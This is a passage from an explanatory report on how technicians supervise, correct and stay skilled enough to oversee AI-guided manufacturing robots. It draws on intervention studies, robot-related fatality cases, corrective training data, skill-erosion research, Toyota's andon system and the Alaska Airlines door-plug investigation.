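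Each person watched the same four recorded missions, in which the robot got stuck or chose a poor route. They could intervene once per mission by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. Placing the waypoint stopped the recording, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than both other groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall, while people who knew such robots gave it time to free itself. One experienced participant later thought the robot would probably have recovered without help.

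The early interventions were not very useful. When a novice stepped in, the study detected no increase in the ground the robot explored compared with the robot working alone. Intermediate and experienced participants did significantly better than both the novices and the unaided robot. Experienced participants usually pointed the robot away from the trouble. Others often aimed it badly, and in one mission they sent it into a narrow tunnel. In another mission, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had chosen a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few people noticed.

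Confidence was a poor indicator of performance. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8. Intermediates performed much better than novices but rated theirs at 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 people answered this question.

Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help. Twenty-five said they would help if it asked, and the other two had no preference. Jiang and colleagues describe the preference for requests as strongest among novices, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The simulated robot never made a request, so these results show only what participants said they preferred. The earlier experiment with real alerts is better evidence on whether requests help.

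With only five experienced participants, one or two unusual people could have changed that group's results. The main statistical tests also appear to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four. This would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The participants were CSIRO and Monash University staff and doctoral students who worked at a computer. They made a single intervention per mission and could not correct a bad one.

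The largest difference from factory work is how much harm waiting can do. An exploring robot that stalls for 20 seconds loses only that time and may free itself, but a drilling robot with oil on its lens will not recover by itself, and each further hole it drills is permanent. Waiting patiently, as the experienced operators did, could therefore be a bad habit at the fuselage panel, and reacting early, as the novices did, could save a part.

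This suggests that a plant should let anyone pause the robot early, because a pause between holes does little harm. The correction should wait for someone whose past corrections have worked well.

### Deaths while clearing faults

Correcting a robot often means entering its cell, the fenced area where it works. In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, a study for NIOSH, the American institute for occupational safety research, Layne (2023) found 41 robot-related deaths over 26 years in the national census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck or crushed the person.

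Maintenance appears in the records for 24 of the 41 cases. Seventeen of these records describe the task, and in 12 it was routine: freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones. Some of that rise may come from better records, because the descriptions became longer. The figures don't measure how dangerous an intervention is, since nobody counted the interventions that ended safely. Layne judged that most cases involved traditional industrial robots, so they are evidence about robot cells in general, not learned models.

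Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) studied non-fatal injuries in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. They identified 1,076 claims, and the annual number fell by 51% over the period. Welders filed 11% of the claims and industrial machinery mechanics 5%, although the occupation was unknown in more than a fifth. The researchers suggest that newer safety standards contributed to the fall, but their data can't separate the effect of the standards from that of other changes in Ohio's factories.

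### The death at Ventra Ionia

Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died on 7 July 2015 at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan plant that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021). It gives the sequence of events that both sides considered most likely.

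Retractable walls divided the line into six zones. Robots in zone 130 put parts into fixtures in zone 140, where other robots welded them, and a robot from zone 150 reached over a lowered wall to take them out. That day a hitch sat crooked in its fixture. The zone 150 robot couldn't pull it free and stopped with its arm stretched across the wall.

Holbrook entered zone 150 and found the fault. To fix it, she had to go into zone 140 with the robot's teach pendant. The procedure was to walk out, go to the zone 140 door, press a button to stop that zone and raise its walls, and put a lock on the open door. Instead, she climbed over the lowered wall. The wall would normally have risen when she shut down zone 150, but the stuck arm was lying across it.

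Zone 140 therefore still had power, and the wall on its far side was still down. After she moved the stuck robot, a sensor apparently registered the fixture as empty, although it still held the crooked hitch. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause this error. A zone 130 robot brought in the next part and crushed her head against the hitch.

Michigan's safety agency issued one serious citation because nobody had used lockout, according to Michigan State University's *Case 404*. Lockout means cutting a machine's power and securing the switch with a personal lock so nobody can turn it back on.

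The technician broke the procedure, and the court found no explanation for it. But the fault had also disabled the barrier between her and the live zone, and the quickest way to reach the problem was over it. Within hours, the plant had the line reprogrammed so that opening any door would shut down all the zones involved. Each stop now meant some lost production, but the change evidently wasn't difficult to make.

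Her correction to the stuck robot seems to have worked, which may have let the next robot move. OSHA describes a similar accident in which a robot waiting for a signal from a dirty sensor resumed its path and struck the service worker who had cleaned the sensor. In OSHA's *Case Study 2*, an employee freeing a jammed arm tripped an electric eye, and the arm cycled and injected grease into the employee's arm. A technician who enters a cell therefore needs to know what could start each machine that can reach them, though it is far safer if none of the machines can move.

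### Recovering and restarting safely

Before starting a recovery task that doesn't require the robot to move, the technician locks out power to the robot and to any neighbouring robot that can reach the same space. If the robot has to move, the technician uses manual mode, for which OSHA gives a maximum speed of 250 millimetres a second. At that speed, an arm still travels 25 centimetres in the second someone might need to react. The pendant has a three-position switch that allows movement only while the technician holds it halfway. Letting go or squeezing hard, as a frightened person might, stops the robot.

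The technician next deals with the cause and the affected parts. In the case of the oily lens, the technician cleans it, gauges the holes drilled since the last good check, and finds out where the oil came from. If the source of the oil isn't found, the fault will probably return.

Before restarting the robot, the technician should also check that the production record matches the panel. If the robot stopped midway through hole 18, the record may list that hole as complete or as not started, and the robot could then skip it or drill it twice.

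Restarting a robot after an intervention takes particular care when a learned model controls it, because the robot acts on its current camera image instead of resuming at a known line of a program. That image may include a half-drilled hole, a moved clamp or a forgotten rag, which may not have appeared in the model's training data. Before restarting the robot, the technician should return it to an ordinary starting position and clear the scene.

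Everyone then leaves the cell, and the technician restarts the robot from outside, with a clear view of it. In a cautious restart, the robot first drills one hole in a scrap piece at reduced travel speed, and the technician checks the hole with a gauge. OSHA lists time pressure as a cause of accidents, because people hurrying to resume production skip shutdown steps or fail to notice where a colleague is standing.

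### How a correction becomes training data

When a technician corrects a learned robot, the correction may also help train the model, whereas correcting a conventional robot fixes only the current part unless an engineer changes the program. This can be very useful because smooth demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them doesn't learn how to recover from one. If a gripper has tilted a part, for example, the next image may resemble nothing in the training data, and the robot's next movement can make the problem worse.

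Engineers can use a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to teach a robot what to do when it leaves its normal range. They let the trained robot work until it fails, and a person demonstrates the right action from that point. The engineers then add the demonstration to the training data, retrain the model, and repeat the cycle as new failures appear.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes learning-augmented robots on a live electric-motor line at the Neuromeka factory in Pohang, South Korea, where their tasks included inserting and soldering parts. The developers collected corrective demonstrations from failure states and needed less than 20 minutes of real-world data per task.

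At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, a robot learned to take a transparent accessory bag from a pile and tuck it into a cardboard package. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports repeated rounds of training, testing and collecting examples of recovery from specific failures. The data for this one task totaled 2,535 episodes, or about ten hours. Unlike the Pohang case, this one shows that a task can need more than a few corrections.

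Both projects collected this data deliberately. Some companies now want ordinary production workers to do the teaching. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes robots that workers can train by showing them a task, watching them try it and correcting them on the spot. This would make use of experienced technicians' knowledge, but a hurried correction at the end of a shift could also become part of the robot's training.

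### How a wrong correction spreads

Suppose a panel has slipped 2 millimetres in its clamp, and the robot has correctly found the reference mark on it. The technician assumes the clamp has held the panel in place and moves the drill back to the usual position, so the hole ends up in the wrong place on the panel. If the system stores this correction, the model may learn to ignore reference marks that are slightly out of position, even though it needs to follow them.

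A few bad corrections among thousands of examples can matter because corrections concentrate on unusual situations, where the model has little other data. If the plant has recorded only four slipped panels and the technician corrected three of them wrongly, most of the model's data on slipped panels is wrong. Some training methods also give corrections extra weight. *PACER* (2026), a paper on robots that take apart industrial products, cites two systems that prioritise the corrected segments during training.

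The error then spreads through the software. If twelve robots share the model and each drills 120 holes an hour, they drill 1,440 in total. If one hole in 50 looks enough like the slipped panel to trigger the mistake, the plant makes about 29 bad holes an hour on panels the technician has never seen.

Intervening doesn't always require retraining. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) concerns correcting a robot model with a single sentence while leaving the model unchanged. Such a correction is easy to remove, but while it is active, it can affect every later attempt at the task, including those that need no correction.

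The model can also learn the wrong behavior when a technician does not intervene. If the system counts every run without an intervention as a success, it will include faulty runs that the technician missed while busy with another robot.

One partial remedy is to stop treating corrections as perfect examples. *BEE* (2026) notes that people correct robots consistently in some directions and variably in others. For instance, technicians might all hold a drill square to the surface but approach it along different paths. The method keeps the robot close to the human corrections where they agree and gives it more freedom where they vary. In its tests it averaged 91.2%, against 57.5% for the better of two other methods, and needed the fewest human interventions on all the real-world tasks. It would not help with the slipped panel if every technician made the same mistake, because it would keep the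 robot close to that mistake.

A plant can catch those errors only by comparing corrections with the finished part. It should store each correction with the technician's reason and the later gauge reading, and keep the correction out of the training data until someone has checked that the hole was good. After retraining, engineers should test the new model on old failures as well as new ones, run it on one robot first, and keep the previous version ready. These steps delay the benefit of a good correction by days or weeks. Meanwhile, the technician may have to make the same correction several more times, and will reasonably want to know why the robot hasn't learned it.

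## How technicians keep the skill to supervise

To correct a drilling robot well, a technician has to know what a good hole looks and feels like, and many technicians learned this by drilling holes themselves. Once a robot does the drilling, they lose that practice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this matters, using examples from process plants and aircraft cockpits. Her argument runs as follows:

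1. Designers automate the work they can specify and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. Something unusual has probably gone wrong when a person has to take over, so the job then needs more skill than on an ordinary day.
3. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner.
4. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand. Their successors never did, so they never acquire the skill at all.

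Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

### Three kinds of knowledge

To supervise a drilling robot, technicians need to be able to do the work without it. They also need to understand how drilling behaves, for instance how thrust and heat change as a bit wears, and to know how their particular robot tends to fail, such as by mistaking sealant for a reference mark.

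| | How technicians gain it | How they lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand skill | Repeating the work and seeing the results | Disuse |
| Process knowledge | Changing settings, diagnosing faults and checking the outcome | Disuse, or a new material or tool |
| Robot knowledge | Handling this robot's faults and learning what later checks found | Too few faults, a move to another robot, or a model update |

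Hand skill is hard to put into words. *Improving Welding Robotization via Operator Skill Identification, Modeling, and Human-Machine Collaboration* (Lenat, Cheminat and colleagues, 2024) gives welding as an example of work that nobody has yet described well enough for a machine to reproduce. A written procedure therefore can't replace practice. Bainbridge thought that fine timing and the sense of how hard to push fade especially quickly.

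Process knowledge is easier to write down. Lenat (2026), in *Toward an Integrated Cognitive–Ergonomic Architecture for Human–Machine Interaction*, describes a map of the variables that affect a weld bead, compiled from published research and from observing the work. But Bainbridge argued that people understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they also use it and see the results. Automation can hide those results. For example, if a controller slows the feed to compensate for a worn bit, the thrust reading stays level while the bit keeps wearing.

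Technicians learn about robots by dealing with their faults. Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992), in *Operator work design and robotics system performance*, compared 101 shifts on a robotics line with 127 shifts after a new payment system had led operators to handle more of the faults themselves. Uptime improved progressively, at first because operators restarted the line faster after each fault, and later also because they prevented faults. The faster restarts could just mean that operators no longer waited for a specialist, but the prevention suggests that they had learned why the robots failed. The new payment system may also have made them try harder. The robots long predate today's learned models, whose failures may be harder to understand.

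### How well the argument holds up

Factory automation leaves people with routine work as well as rare and difficult cases. Most of the maintenance tasks described in Layne's study of fatal robot accidents were routine. A newly installed robot may also fail often, and Bainbridge accepted that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice. Skill loss is therefore more likely to become a problem once the robot has improved, when managers may have stopped worrying about skill loss.

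Some evidence suggests that taking over from a robot requires skill. In the CSIRO simulation, novices' interventions brought no measurable benefit, though the task was exploring tunnels rather than factory work.

Among studies of how fast skill fades, the closest to manufacturing comes from process control. The Center for Operator Performance, an industry research group, commissioned James Henry of Lamar University to study advanced process control, software that makes many of the adjustments in a refinery or chemical plant. Henry trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a simulated debutaniser, a column that separates butane from heavier liquids. The students then worked with the automation on for different lengths of time.

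After one week of automation, the students lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 30%, and it was no lower after six. Dave Strobhar, the center's founder, gave these figures in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), without saying how many students took part. He expects working operators to show the same pattern with different numbers. People usually forget a new skill faster than one they have used for years, so an experienced technician would probably take longer than two weeks to lose this much skill, though a new one could lose it that quickly.

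*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer-running case at an accounting firm in northern Europe, based on 25 interviews with 16 people. From 2008, the firm used software that calculated the depreciation of clients' assets and produced the tax reports. The software was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking its reports. After seven years, managers wanted to simplify the firm's IT, so they replaced the software with a general system that lacked these functions.

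Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that didn't match. The old software had been allocating certain depreciation differences automatically, and the accountants hadn't realised this needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors.

One accountant with 15 years at the firm felt unsure how to do work she had once known well. Two others, who had joined at about the time the software arrived, had never learned the finer points. The case fits Bainbridge's claims that experts lose skill and that their successors never gain it. The evidence comes from people's recollections, since nobody had tested the accountants beforehand. A factory with independent gauges would probably notice such a problem sooner, but one that relied on the robot's own records might not.

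The best-known medical evidence that using AI erodes skill has limits. In a study at several centres, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterwards. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that an observational study can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that an earlier randomised trial had found no benefit from the same class of AI, which makes it harder to argue that doctors had come to depend on it.

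Gan and Gan cite simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills needed to fly by hand. They also cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. If technicians are like pilots, one with twenty years of drilling experience might still drill a clean hole but struggle to work out why the robot can't.

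### When an update changes the robot's failures

Technicians lose hand skill and process knowledge gradually, but a model update can make their knowledge of the robot obsolete immediately. Retraining a model can change its response to any image, including images it used to handle correctly.

Suppose the old model misplaces 10 holes in 10,000, eight of them beside smears of sealant. The technicians know this and gauge every hole near sealant, so they catch eight and miss two. An update cuts the errors to four, one near sealant and three beside polished edges. If the technicians keep checking as before, they catch one and miss three, so more bad holes escape than with the old model even though the robot makes 60% fewer errors.

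These numbers are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. The robot looks the same after an update, so technicians see no reason to change their habits. A confidence score of 80 may also mean something different than it did the day before. If the supplier installs updates remotely, the night shift might learn of one only by noticing a difference in the holes the robot makes.

### The argument in 2026

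In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code, with little human direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because an agent produces more than its user can properly review, so the user starts approving its work without much thought and gets less practice at judging it.

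They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, training can favour confident output that is easy to skim, which encourages reviewers to approve it with even less care. The same can happen to a factory robot trained on faulty runs that a technician missed.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. They rely partly on users' own reports of fading attention, which are weak evidence of lasting skill loss. The speed of change matters in factories too, because technicians can't learn how a robot fails if its failures change every month. But a plant can often choose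 when to install an update.

People can also lose skill without anyone being careless. Gan and Gan model an organisation that weighs the cost of keeping people in practice against the cost of missed errors. A better automated checker makes human skill less valuable while it works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical example, error detection is 86.8% with the least informative checker and 99.3% with the most informative one. When the checker first fails, detection drops to 75.0% in the first case and 21.5% in the second.

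Those percentages depend on assumed costs and do not describe real organisations. In the model, the better checker still lowers the total expected cost, so buying it is reasonable. Even so, an aircraft plant has good reason to set a minimum level of human skill, because a single missed error can be disastrous. In the example, keeping enough skill to detect half of all errors during any failure raises the cost with the best checker by about 15%.

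### Manual skills that a plant can let go

A plant doesn't need to preserve every skill that a robot replaces. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation, but that losing expertise is a problem where workers remain accountable for tasks they don't understand. According to Strobhar, some batch plants have automation so complex that they accept that nobody can run the process by hand if the automation fails.

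Technicians could reasonably lose some hand skill in drilling, because the robot can stop between holes. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive. The technician then never has to take over halfway through a hole or drill as fast as the robot. But if the plant intends to finish panels by hand during a breakdown, it needs people who can still drill to production standard.

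Oversight still requires a technician to recognise a bad hole by gauge and touch, work out what caused it, know where this robot tends to go wrong, and move and restart it safely. It is less clear whether someone can learn all this without ever drilling by hand. Toyota assumes that hand work matters. In the presentation *Monozukuri Supporting Toyota's Competitiveness*, Toyota executive Kawai (2018) says that workers should fully establish a job by hand before automating it, and that a robot can write a character beautifully only if a skilled person teaches it.

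That is a good argument about teaching robots, but supervising them may take less hands-on practice. A technician might learn as much about worn bits from gauging a hundred holes that a colleague deliberately drilled with them as from drilling the holes. Plants that choose this cheaper method should check that it works before their last experienced drillers retire.

### Remedies and what they cost

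Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". He was talking about medicine, but the evidence for remedies in factories is no stronger, so plants have to choose among plausible ones partly by price.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some process plants have switched off advanced control for a week at a time, which Strobhar called "very expensive training". He thinks an hour per shift might work better, though he has no data on the right timing. At 30 seconds per hole, the drilling robot makes 960 holes in eight hours. If a technician drills 30 holes an hour by hand, one hour of practice on the real panel reduces the shift's output by 90 holes, or about 9%. Practising on scrap avoids that loss, but someone else then has to watch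 the robot.

Toyota recovers some of the cost of manual practice by using it to improve its machines. NZ Herald reported that the company set up about 100 workspaces with mostly manual work across its Japanese factories in three years, and used the lessons to reprogram machines and reduce waste. The Japan Times' *Gods edging out robots at Toyota facility* (2014) describes one where people hammer glowing metal into crankshafts, a job robots had been doing. Reducing waste doesn't prove that these workers are better at catching a robot's errors.

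Simulators let technicians practise handling faults that are too rare or dangerous to produce for real. In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) tested a virtual-reality refresher on 24 trainee chemical technicians, who then made fewer errors in emergency scenarios and responded faster. The result is encouraging, but the group was small and included only trainees.

A simulator can be simple. Shepherd (1992) advises simulating the task rather than the equipment, so technicians may be able to practise some kinds of diagnosis with only thrust curves and photographs of holes. Bainbridge warns that people can't learn to spot a fault that develops over time from still pictures, and that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Drills should therefore also teach general methods, such as checking the sensor before assuming the robot is at fault.

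Control Design describes an even cheaper option for process plants, which is to hold occasional one-hour decision-making exercises at the start of a shift. If diagnostic skill fades faster than manual skill, as the aviation evidence suggests, these exercises are probably more useful than an hour of manual practice.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. At the panel, a technician might spend four days with the robots and one at a manual inspection bench. But people who rotate among many different robots lose some robot knowledge with each move. In the study by Wall and colleagues, operators began to prevent faults only after they had been handling them for a while.

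Technicians need to practice before a failure occurs. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Their initial skill must still be sufficient after three rounds of loss, so it has to start at 1/0.9³, or 1.372, times the required level. Some regulators set minimums for this reason. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep their active status, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision. A factory could set a similar minimum for fault diagnosis or manual inspection.

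A plant with too few skilled inspectors can have its staff reject parts more readily while the automated checker is down. In the example where detection fell to 21.5%, accepting false alarms on 20% of good items instead of 5% raised detection to 50.6%. For fuselage panels, the extra false alarms would be expensive if each one meant scrapping a panel, but much less so if it only meant another gauge reading.

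New technicians need a way to gain skill. Tsipursky (2026), in *Do Not Let AI Erase CNC Apprenticeships*, an opinion piece about machine shops, distinguishes automating beginners' tasks from eliminating their jobs. A plant that hires only experienced people saves money until they retire. Apprentices work slowly and take up experienced colleagues' time, but those colleagues probably know things that a searchable manual can't hold, as Holmes (2026) argues in *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, another opinion piece.

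How apprentices use AI also affects the skill they develop. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* reports an experiment in which 102 people trained for a quality-control task. Those whose AI made the decisions for them learned less, while those who used it as an aid coped better when it failed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment with logic puzzles, in which people's later unaided skill depended more on how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than on how often they had asked the AI for help. Apprentices should therefore probably judge each hole before they see the software's result, even where experienced inspectors don't.

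After a model update, technicians need notice and some retraining, but the accounting firm shows that information alone may not be enough. The firm's software notified users of each update and explained the reasons for it, its maker offered training, and a designated colleague passed on what they had learned. One accountant recalled not paying attention during the internal sessions because the software already took care of everything.

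Practice on actual failures should hold technicians' attention better. Before installing an update, engineers can show technicians images that only the old model or only the new one gets right, and ask them to predict where the next errors will occur. The technicians can then gauge the first 300 holes drilled after the update, which takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. If all 300 are good, the plant can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of holes are bad, but a rarer new failure could still exist. Installing updates quarterly instead of monthly would cut this work by two-thirds, but the robot would keep its known faults for longer.

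## Authority, production pressure and blame

A technician who can recognise a bad hole may still let the panel pass. Suppose the technician feels a slight burr on a hole near the end of a shift that is behind schedule. Everyone on the line will notice if the technician stops work, and if the hole turns out to be good, they will know who caused the delay. If the hole is bad and the technician says nothing, a crack may appear years later, after dozens of people have worked on the aircraft and signed for parts of it.

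A technician who passes the hole for this reason lacks what Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions", but this may be due more to the job than to the person.

### What a stop costs the technician and the firm

An example with invented numbers shows how far the two can diverge. A stop costs the firm $2,000 in lost time, and an escape costs it $100,000 more than repairing the hole straight away. The firm gains from a stop whenever the chance of a bad hole is above 2,000/100,000, or 2%.

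A needless stop costs the technician the equivalent of $50, in lost bonus and an awkward talk with the supervisor. Letting a bad hole through costs the technician $1,000, but only if someone later finds the hole and traces it back to the technician, which happens 5% of the time. The expected cost of letting a bad hole through is therefore also $50, so the technician gains from stopping only if the hole is more likely to be bad than good.

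In the earlier example of a failure detector, about 9% of alarms were real. After such an alarm, the expected costs are:

| | Firm | Technician |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | $2,000 | $45.50 |
| Let it continue | $9,000 | $4.50 |

Stopping saves the firm $7,000 and costs the technician $41. When the chance of a bad hole is between 2% and 50%, a stop benefits the firm but leaves the technician worse off.

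The firm could close this gap by punishing escapes more severely, but the penalty would have to rise from $1,000 to $49,000 before the technician stopped at 2%. Such a penalty would also encourage concealment, because a technician who realises the next morning that hole 214 was bad faces a 5% chance of the penalty by keeping quiet and a certain penalty by owning up. Tracing every escape to the technician would lower the threshold to about 5% without a harsher penalty, though the incentive to hide a mistake before anyone found it would remain.

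The better remedy is probably to reduce what a needless stop costs the technician. If that cost fell from $50 to $1, the technician would stop the robot when the chance of a defect reached about 2%, as the firm wants. Some technicians would then stop too often, but an escaped defect costs the firm 50 times as much as a needless stop.

The example leaves out conscience and pride in the work, which lead many technicians to stop even when doing so hurts them. It also assumes that everyone in the firm has the same interests. A supervisor whose bonus depends on panels per shift has much the same incentives as the technician, so requiring technicians to ask a supervisor before stopping adds little protection. The firm may also give too little weight to escaped defects, since part of the harm falls on passengers and airlines.

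### How Toyota's stop cord works

Toyota has tried for decades to make it easy to stop production, an approach it calls jidoka, or "automation with a human touch". A machine that detects a fault stops itself, and a worker who notices one pulls a stop cord. Either event lights the andon, a board that shows where the problem is and alerts the person in charge. The idea comes from Sakichi Toyoda, the group's founder, who in 1896 developed a loom that stopped when a thread broke.

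A plant with AI-guided robots still needs people who look for faults and are willing to pull the cord, because a learned model can make errors that trigger no alarm. Toyota says that people no longer need to watch machines that detect their own faults, but that works only for faults like a broken thread, which a simple device can detect.

Pulling the cord doesn't usually stop the line immediately. A 1992 Toyota booklet, quoted in LeanBlog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), says that the line keeps running to a fixed position while the supervisor rushes to the station. This gives the supervisor time to solve the problem and keeps the stations in step if the line does stop. Another LeanBlog post (2026), citing Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, says that the fixed position is the end of one work cycle and that the team leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds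 to reach the worker, help, and pull the cord again to cancel the stop. Most problems are solved this way without stopping the line.

Toyota UK's *Andon* says that every worker may stop the line over a perceived threat to quality, while a reader's comment below it quotes Toyota's Kentucky plant as calling the cord "more of an alert system". The two descriptions are compatible because pulling the cord starts a countdown, and the line stops unless someone solves the problem before it ends. The worker doesn't have to persuade anyone that the line should stop, and it still stops if no leader responds.

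LeanBlog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) reports that Toyota expects workers to pull the cord even when they only suspect a problem, and that a team leader arrives within seconds to help. Needless pulls are therefore part of the job. In the numerical example, this would reduce both the technician's $50 and the firm's $2,000. If nine pulls in ten ended without a stop, the average pull would cost the firm about $200 plus the leader's time.

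Leaders can respond this quickly only if they are free. According to LeanBlog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026), their standard work is to be available rather than to produce parts every second, and they investigate the causes of earlier calls when the board is quiet. A manager looking for savings could easily mistake this for idleness and give them parts to make, leaving nobody free to respond when a worker pulls the cord.

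A button that stops the drilling robot after the current hole could do the same job if it also alerted a leader. But many problems in aircraft work take far longer than 30 seconds to resolve. If an engineer needs two days to decide whether an oversized hole is acceptable, managers will be tempted to move the fuselage along in the meantime. If they do, someone has to keep track of the unfinished job.

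### When workers use their authority to stop

Many companies give workers the same formal right. The management writer Mark Graban notes in *Psychological Safety* (2024) that the cord is "easily copied" but works only with supporting behaviour, including a prompt and helpful response. He writes that at Toyota plants, the chimes and music that accompany the pulls play almost continually.

LeanBlog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at one Toyota plant pulled the andon cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at a Ford plant pulled it about twice. These figures are old and second-hand, and the plants may have differed in size and in what counted as a reason to pull. But Ford's workers are unlikely to have met only a thousandth as many problems, so most of the gap probably reflects how willing workers at each plant were to pull the cord.

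Graban also writes LeanBlog and admires Toyota's methods, so these accounts are likely to show the practice at its best. They also don't show how many of the 2,000 pulls caught a real defect. The count is still useful to a plant with AI-guided robots. If technicians there have used their stop authority only twice in six months, managers should find out why before concluding that the robots are working well.

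### The 737-9 door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as the plane climbed through about 14,800 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. The main source on what went wrong is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

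People opened the plug, closed it and signed the records, and no AI-guided robot was involved. The case is therefore evidence about records and checks at a manufacturer of high-value products, but not about how technicians supervise learned models.

Workers for the fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had to replace five faulty rivets beside the plug at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. To reach the rivets, someone had to open the plug and take out the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and called for an inspection.

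| Date in 2023 | What happened | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | Someone painted over the rivets without replacing them | Spirit's contractors recorded them as replaced, and Boeing's inspectors as "just painted over" |
| 18 September | Someone opened the plug | No removal record |
| 19 September | Someone closed the plug without its bolts | No record of the closure |
| 20 September | A Boeing inspector approved the area for insulation | All the listed rivet work was complete |

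The inspector who gave the final approval told investigators that giving it didn't involve looking at the aircraft. She checked that others had signed off the rivet steps, and they had. Wall panels covered the plug by then, so she couldn't have seen it from inside the cabin. By contrast, Boeing's inspectors had caught the false rivet entry two weeks earlier, evidently because they examined the rivets.

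When a checkpoint depends on an earlier record, a missing record can cause the check to be skipped without anyone noticing. At Renton, a missing record meant that no inspection took place and the aircraft moved on, whereas Toyota's line stops if nobody responds to a call. A plant has a similar weakness if it schedules a gauge check only when a drilling robot's software reports something unusual.

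The paperwork was also easy to get wrong. The removal instruction was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and it featured in 16 regulatory compliance issues from 2018 to 2023. The only door worker with experience opening these plugs was on leave both days, and no door specialists were on duty when someone closed the plug. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration contributed.

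The investigation doesn't support adding production pressure to this list. Several workers mentioned pressure, but most didn't consider it excessive, and none said that anyone had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. The NTSB planned a wider survey of Boeing's staff for October 2024, postponed it because of a strike, and then dropped it because the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. It concluded that it could not assess whether adverse pressure had existed.

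The case also does not show that anyone saw the missing bolts and decided to keep quiet. On the evening of 19 September, staff exchanged a photograph of the closed plug with three of the bolt positions visible and empty, but they were discussing how to restore the cabin interior. They may not have known what should have been there.

Most of the production staff interviewed said they were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, but few had ever used Boeing's formal reporting programme, Speak Up. Some doubted that a report would change anything, and some feared it would reflect badly on them. One manager had some fear of reprisal. The group was too small to show how common such fears were at Boeing.

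Boeing and Spirit later designed a change that depends less on paperwork. Two extra devices hold the plug in place if the bolts are missing, and workers can't install the wall panels until the devices are engaged. Lanyards keep removed bolts hanging in view. This is close to jidoka, because the mistake blocks the next step. In May 2025 the companies were still working on certification and expected to start fitting the devices to new aircraft in 2026.

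### Blaming the nearest person

The NTSB never found out who opened or closed the plug. In June 2024, during the investigation, Boeing's senior vice president of quality told journalists that "we know the move crew closed the plug", meaning the workers who prepare aircraft to leave the factory. At the NTSB's hearing that August, she agreed that the interviews didn't identify who had closed it. A door team leader told investigators that he felt at risk of reprisal as the company looked for those involved. The NTSB observed that such a climate would discourage anyone who knew more from saying so.

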